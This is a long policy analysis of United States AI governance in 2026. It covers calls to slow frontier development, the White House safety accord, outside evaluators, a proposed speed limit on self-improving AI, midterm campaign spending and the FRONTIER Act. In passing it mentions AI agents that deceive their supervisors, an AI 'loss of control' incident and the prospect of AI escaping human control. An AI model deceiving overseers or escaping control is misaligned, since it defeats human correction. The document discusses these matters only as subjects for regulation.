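The argument about research is partly persuasive, because safety researchers can learn more from an agent that actually deceives its supervisors than from a chatbot that barely could. But the campaigners of 2023 had proposed using a pause to write safety protocols and set up regulators. Governments could have started on both without better models to study, and in 2026 the United States still had no federal safety law for frontier models.

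### Agreement from rivals, and three objections

Musk, whose AI company xAI had become part of SpaceX, replied the same day that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The three men compete directly and rarely agree in public, though Amodei's company, Anthropic, was renting a large amount of data centre capacity from Musk's company.

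David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, objected that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without a new law. This is true, and OpenAI had already slowed work on Astra, but a company that slows down alone cannot make its competitors follow. Anthropic had made this argument earlier in the year, saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A law would bind the companies that did not volunteer, which a regulator would worry about most.

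Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, favoured speed. His company sells the chips that AI developers use, so it would probably lose sales if they trained fewer models. Even so, the harm that delay could do is a real objection to slowing down. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he argued that AI progress would still seem fast even if companies slowed it. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, which have to be both punctual and safe. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," Reese told the Associated Press in a story that ABC News ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

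The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to "stop open source" and concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. None of the three steps would ban open weights, though Heck's proposal could prevent some open releases, as SB 1047 could have. A slowdown could also help companies that already lead, and by September Anthropic was arguably one of them.

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei consistently favours rules that would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has. Palihapitiya feared that new rules would entrench Anthropic, while Karpf wanted the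 government to write tougher ones without letting the industry design them.

The suspicion about motives is fair, but it does not settle whether a slowdown is a good idea. Musk and Altman had no obvious reason to endorse a plan that would help only Anthropic. A licence based on a company's present practices would deserve much more suspicion than a speed limit for all companies, which would constrain the leader at least as much as its challengers.

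### Competition with China

Trump answered Amodei the next day. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". The second remark is the simplest form of the China argument, which any proposal to slow down has to address.

Amodei accepted part of it. He considered it dangerous to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. As ABC News set out, he ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty:

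- The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
- A harder one would commit both sides to testing models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
- Harder still would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

He thought slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compared this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

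The comparison with nuclear arms control works better for the aim of an agreement than for its verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but AI self-improvement takes place on a company's own servers and may look like ordinary computing from outside. Inspectors would need access to the software as well as the building, which is a lot to ask of a rival government. A ban on dangerous uses is easier to agree on because neither side gains much by breaking it, but for the same reason it would do little to slow the race.

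Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, given that energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. He also saw a contradiction in expecting the country that builds AI first to control it, if AI is powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant and may escape human control.

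Asking China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips also creates some tension. A limit on the speed of AI development that preserves an American lead appeals to Americans, but China might refuse it for the same reason. The two governments took a small step in September, when the White House announced plans for a hotline the countries could use to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline would not limit development, but governments that cannot exchange accident reports are unlikely to agree on anything more ambitious.

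### Antitrust law

An agreement to delay better products, even if only American companies joined it, could look like a violation of antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety.

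On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American courts usually require evidence that competitors agreed, and similar public statements are weak evidence of that. The suit could still discourage executives from meeting to discuss a slowdown, because their messages to each other could become evidence.

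In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies can each slow down without a new law, but they take a legal risk if they do it together. Another weakness in Sacks's objection is that the government has a simpler solution if it wants a slowdown. Congress could set the same limit for every company, and the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

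### The White House accord

At a meeting convened by the White House on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the attendees.

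The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", which combine internal and external reviews. They include outside evaluators, oversight by an independent board, and protections against AI systems entering systems they should not. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reported that Trump planned to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

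No company faces a penalty for breaking the accord. Like the promises companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, it relies on them to police themselves, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". It addresses recent failures more directly than the earlier promises could, since the outside evaluators and the protections against unauthorised access address problems that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The accord does not limit the speed of development, and at the same meeting Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which would make faster development possible.

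The signatories interpreted the text differently. Amodei called it only "a start". Huang said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", which is hard to dispute and contains no commitment. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The text allows for possible future "laws or regulations" but does not guarantee any.

On the same day, a senator objected to a bill that would have made reviews of frontier models mandatory, blocking it. A single objection can stop a bill from passing by unanimous consent, so the defeat does not show how many senators opposed it. It left the United States with a voluntary accord and no mandatory federal review.

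### Outside evaluators

Companies have done more to carry out embedded evaluation than any other part of Amodei's plan. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

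Amodei likened such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors work because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators without that backing depend on the company's goodwill. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn much less than the company's engineers, they may hope for a job there, and if they earn as much, the money may come from the company's investors. He thought they would probably end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

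In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that was merely loyal to the company would probably not have published that. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

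Karpf is therefore right that these arrangements are no substitute for regulation. They are still an improvement on 2023, when the public had only the companies' own accounts of how they were meeting their commitments. A law could keep the same evaluators and remove companies' power to end their access.

### The speed limit of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He wanted the law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

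The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A simplified model shows what such a wait can do. Suppose a company needs *T* days to build a new model with help from the previous one, and must first wait *W* days. It can then complete at most

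365 ÷ (*T* + *W*)

generations a year. The table uses invented values of *T*.

| Days needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait barely slows development when a model takes half a year to build, but it slows it considerably if AI shortens the process to a few days, as Amodei fears. In that case, a 90-day wait would allow fewer than four generations a year. The real effect would be smaller than the table implies, because the company could keep working with its older models while it waited. A regulator would also have to define a "new" model, or a company could avoid the wait by making many small updates.

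Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and said that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. The delay is about a quarter as long as the pause that campaigners requested in 2023, but this time a leading company carried it out. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI joined the call for guardrails.

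Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Shares move for many reasons, but there was no sign that investors punished the company for delaying a model. That weakens the claim that commercial pressure makes any slowdown impossible, though investors may also have expected the delay to cost Anthropic little.

The table lists the main steps that companies had taken or announced by the beginning of December.

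| Step | Status | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Began work | No law requires Anthropic to continue |
| Four outside assessors at OpenAI | Agreements in place | OpenAI can redact information and ask for delays |
| Later pretraining at Anthropic | Under way | Covers one model |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | Announced | Much shorter than the wait proposed for the law |
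| More safety staff at Anthropic | Staff moving | Numbers do not show results |
| Later stock market listing for OpenAI | Postponed | OpenAI decides when it is ready |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei on state laws and liability but criticised Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company can set high safety standards and make others copy them. Mowshowitz replied that a leading company also encourages everyone to build superintelligence sooner, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. Amodei conceded in his essay that leading speeds up the field, and that a company can influence others' standards without leading, although less strongly. Those concessions make it harder to justify staying in the lead on safety grounds alone.

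### A lawsuit for a halt and two international appeals

Public Citizen and other nonprofits wanted more than the companies had offered. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and cited warnings from the companies' own executives that AI could threaten humanity.

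Executives who speak about the danger therefore face legal trouble from both the subscribers and the nonprofits. The subscribers treat support for a slowdown as evidence of a conspiracy, while the nonprofits treat the same kind of warning as evidence that the companies are knowingly endangering the public. The nonprofits are asking a judge for the preemptive restriction they failed to get from legislators. Courts are used to deciding whether a business practice is unfair, but a judge would find it much harder to decide which AI research is too dangerous and to supervise a ban on it for years.

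On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, because when one company discovered a flaw, others could soon check their own systems for it.

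On 23 November the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres has no power to impose a framework. His request would have the most effect if the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, both acted on it.

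## Voters, campaign money and the bills before the new Congress

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which groups on several sides of the AI debate spent heavily on congressional candidates. Democrats won control of Congress, according to TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027 and will inherit several proposals for a national law on frontier models.

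### What Americans have told pollsters

Polls on worry about AI, support for new rules and voting need to be read separately, because a person can worry about AI without wanting new rules, and can want rules without choosing a candidate because of them.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

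| Year | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT first became popular and the open letters appeared. Concern then stayed level while the models improved greatly. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of adults who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 (of 5,458 surveyed) to 31% in 2024 (of 5,835), and did not change in 2025. Most of the others said it does equal amounts of harm and good. Both results can be right, since people may feel uneasy about a technology they think does as much good as harm.

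In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. They asked about the speed of AI development, so the result doesn't extend either of the older series. In the same poll, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

More Americans support regulating AI than are concerned about it. In 2024, 58% of Pew's respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible. They chose the rules by 80% to 9%. Gallup's question is better than the ones campaigners paid for in 2023 and 2025 because it mentions a drawback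 of regulation. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

A Republican administration has been removing rules on AI, while a narrow majority of Republicans would probably add to them. But "rules for AI safety" could mean anything from labels on pictures to licences for models, and support for a particular bill can depend heavily on how a poll words the question, as the rival polls on California's Senate Bill 1047 showed.

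The evidence about votes is much weaker. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a local data centre and a voter afraid that AI will cause human extinction would have given the same answer. The poll also can't show how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI, because voters often endorse a reason for a choice they had already made.

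### The donors and their demands

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The most detailed guide to them is *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), from the Higher Ground Institute. It divides AI politics into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The first three correspond closely to the accelerationist, safety and ethics camps. It also splits populists into left and right and adds the Pragmatists, who help write bills but stay out of campaigns. Only the Tech Right, AI Safety and the AI Populists had super PACs.

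| Group | Main funders | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers also gave to its super PACs | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties |
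| Guardrails Alliance | Employees of AI companies; unions of teachers and professors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates who accept it |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |

Leading the Future and Public First each run one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The populist groups mostly attacked candidates. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together.

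The institute is politically progressive and has a stake in the account it gives, but most of its figures come from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), through a tracker run by the publication Transformer. These figures show that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups together. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, that put the total at $79 million across 68 seats. The two totals are fairly close, and both are small beside the more than $400 million that Elon Musk alone gave in the midterms.

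The figures for single races and networks are less certain. Leading the Future spent $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to the FEC records that Gage used, but $4.8 million according to press reports. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, yet the tracker shows its side spending only $27.9 million. Some of the $100 million may have been pledges. The tracker also counts only spending for and against federal candidates, which leaves out salaries, state races and general advertising, so the $27.9 million is best treated as a minimum. Final reports for the election period were due on 3 December, so all these totals may rise.

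The groups that wanted more regulation spent about 60% more than their opponents, and much of their money came from Anthropic, a frontier AI company. Anthropic may have been seeking rules that suit it, or supporting laws that would bind it, and the donations are consistent with both. The text of the laws it supports is better evidence of its motives than its spending is.

### What the money bought

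The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, an accelerationist group, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, which the group opposed. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation.

Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing a near-certain winner cannot change the result but may earn some goodwill from a future member of Congress. The network also chose three competitive races and lost all of them: Graham's, Aaron Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

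Gage writes that the network lost every competitive race it entered. That is true only if you leave out Florida's 25th District, where the network backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer. The guide also credits the populist groups with defeating all 11 of their targets, but it counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him, so they had ten targets.

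Among the candidates the guide names for the two large networks, party explains the results better than AI policy does. This comparison excludes the New York primary and the safe seats that the guide doesn't name.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Someone who knew only each candidate's party would have predicted 12 of these 13 results. Public First's successful Democrats included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Wiener won the San Francisco seat long held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his Senate Bill 1047. Rutinel, of Colorado, sponsored an early state law on AI. Public First's one successful Republican was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

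The advertisements are another reason not to treat these races as a referendum on AI. Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided the subject on television and online, as Curi (2026) noted on the morning of the vote in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. A network that wants grateful members of Congress will usually advertise on whichever issues will win the seat, such as prices or immigration, so a voter could watch one of these advertisements without learning that AI was the reason for it.

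### The votes against data centres

Voters went against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

People on the left and right joined in for different reasons. Left-wing populists may object to a very rich company raising households' electricity bills and using up their water, while right-wing populists may object to an outside corporation taking farmland and overruling a small town. Critics on both sides also dislike that developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before negotiations begin. Like the members of the alliance against the moratorium on state AI laws, they did not have to agree on anything else, because they were voting only on a building project or the rules for one.

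Someone who uses a chatbot every day can also reasonably vote against a data centre next door. The noise and power lines affect people nearby, while most of the people who use the computing power live elsewhere, and the site needs few workers once it is running.

A result of 40 out of 41 is too lopsided to be an accident of turnout, and it came from areas with very different politics. But those areas are not a random sample of the country, because opponents usually get a measure onto the ballot where they are already strong. The votes may not slow AI much, since a company turned away by one town can build in another. Matt Little, a Democratic candidate for the House in Minnesota, ran on a proposal for a national ban, which would remove that option.

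### Did voters punish the AI industry?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow also credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the populist groups. Unlike the two large networks, they campaigned on AI, and all their targets lost.

Nine of those ten targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The groups had also picked candidates who looked beatable. Suppose each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, and that the races were independent. All nine would then lose with a probability of

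0.9⁹ ≈ 39%,

even if the advertisements had no effect at all. Races in a wave are not independent, because the same national mood moves them together, and that makes a clean sweep likelier still. Gage concedes that the money and the wave are hard to separate.

The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and a Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat. His loss is the most interesting result for the populists' case, but a single race has too many other possible explanations, such as a strong challenger or a local dispute, to prove it.

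A better test would compare how far Republicans fell in the targeted districts with how far they fell in similar districts where no AI group advertised. If they fell equally in both, the advertisements had no effect. If they lost, for example, nine points where the groups advertised and six elsewhere, the campaign might account for the three-point difference, although comparing so few districts would leave a wide margin of error. The claim that voters punished the industry is well supported for data centres, but it remains unproven for candidates until someone makes this comparison.

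A senator who believes that industry money loses elections may be careful about accepting it, whether or not the belief is true. The new Senate will include Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, whom Guardrails Alliance backed. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, and he wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for a national law is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had led the June draft on federal preemption, introduced it with two other Republicans and two other Democrats on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Erin Houchin said incidents like the hack "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Scott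 Franklin, another Republican, liked that the bill left start-ups alone. The Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but wanted something that could pass and be signed.

The bill has three tiers of duties, and each developer must also meet the requirements of the tiers below its own. The tests for the upper two tiers cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

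| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
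| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

SB 53's revenue test of $500 million a year can exclude a developer that has raised billions from investors but sold very little. The federal test would cover more of these developers, though not all. For example, a laboratory that spent $2 billion over three years and earned $40 million would remain in the lowest tier.

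An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds but could not lower them. That is a serious flaw, because better algorithms might eventually let developers train a dangerous model with less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold, and only Congress could then extend the law to it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an incident more broadly than California's law does. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is killed or injured. OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which California officials considered too minor for their own law. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

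### Auditors and verifiers

The yearly audit checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, continuously assesses whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. SB 53 has no equivalent of this assessment.

For the verifier, "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Gary Marcus proposed a similar test to the Senate in 2023, but wanted developers to pass it before a wide release. The verifier's test is much easier to meet than the pause letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

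Someone has to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion (both figures are invented). The benefits exceed the expected cost only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A verifier who puts it at 2% would have to fail the model, and one who puts it at 0.1% would have to pass it. Experts who spent eight weeks arguing about such numbers barely changed their estimates, so a developer may learn more from a verifier's reputation than from its methods, and choose a verifier on that basis.

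The bill tries to limit that kind of shopping. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it could lose the licence if models it had assessed fell short. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. These rules improve on the arrangement for the embedded evaluators of autumn 2026, who depend on the companies' goodwill. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone who was badly hurt could sue only for wilful misconduct and would have to meet a high standard of proof, so a careless verifier would risk only its licence.

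A verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. The penalties in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day, apply to a company that fails to respond or misleads officials. They do not clearly apply to a company that responds but declines to follow the recommendations, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is required.

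### The power to stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

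A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Disobeying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

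This is a limited form of preemptive restriction. Officials could act before anyone was hurt, but only against a danger they could describe in writing. Neither Biden's order nor the state laws in force contain anything similar. Using the power is entirely at the discretion of the Secretary, who serves the president, so an administration that dislikes regulation might never use it. An order would also come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published.

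### What would happen to state laws

| Provision | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Company describes its use of assessors | As California | Yearly audit, plus a verifier for the largest |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Loss of control reportable without injury | No | No | Yes |
| Order to stop a model | No | No | Yes |
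| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaching an emergency order |

As written, the federal bill is stronger than the state laws it would replace. In return, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers existing duties, but Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for minors. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general law, so it could probably continue.

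The June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws on developing models, but only for three years. During that debate, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Rep. Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, Roll Call reported. The group is headed by Brad Carson, who also speaks for Public First. The narrower version won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to a release from Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called that version "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

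Carson's group, ARI, objected that the limits on states would begin at once and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports the complaint. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest companies would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if officials took the full 180 days and issued that licence the same day, the two periods would add up to about 18 months. ARI also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is ordinarily true, since no official has to approve a release in advance, but the emergency power would let the Secretary overrule developers.

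Congress could easily fix the timing by letting each state law stand until the matching federal duty took effect. The permanent limit is harder to defend. A national standard has advantages for developers, but Congress has taken years to write its first AI safety law and might take as long to correct it.

### Rival bills and the president's veto

The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam had hoped the committee would debate and amend it that month, and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained during tests. Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, so the new Congress may start from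 a different text.

Other members have competing ideas:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to slow or shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).
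- In October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.
- On the same day Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic risks. Cantwell is well placed to lead that committee under a Democratic majority.
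- The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about definitions, which only a full legal text can settle.

The first of these would need changes to fit with the FRONTIER Act, which makes the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Congress would have to choose which department gets that power. The requirement to be able to shut down a model comes from SB 1047, and no state law in force includes it.

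Any of these bills also needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024, and even with a gain of more than 40 they are well short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto there. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push the new majority towards lighter rules.

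Judging by its record, the White House will probably raise three objections. The first is that the companies already promised outside reviews in the September accord, so a law would add paperwork without adding safety. This objection is weak, because the accord has no penalties. The second is that a power to suspend American models would help China. That would matter if a Secretary used the power often, but the bill makes this difficult. The third is that the FRONTIER Act displaces too few state laws, since it leaves alone many of the rules on automated decisions that the president's order of December 2025 was meant to challenge. This is a real policy disagreement and the most likely subject of a bargain, in which the bill would preempt more state laws in exchange for the president's signature. The bill would then probably lose some of the supporters it gained when the preemption clause was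 narrowed in July.

Without the president's approval, Democrats can use committees to hold hearings, demand documents and question executives under oath. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect inquiries from early in the new Congress. It also advised them to check that their voluntary commitments matched what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that signed the White House accord may therefore have to explain under oath how it has kept its promises.
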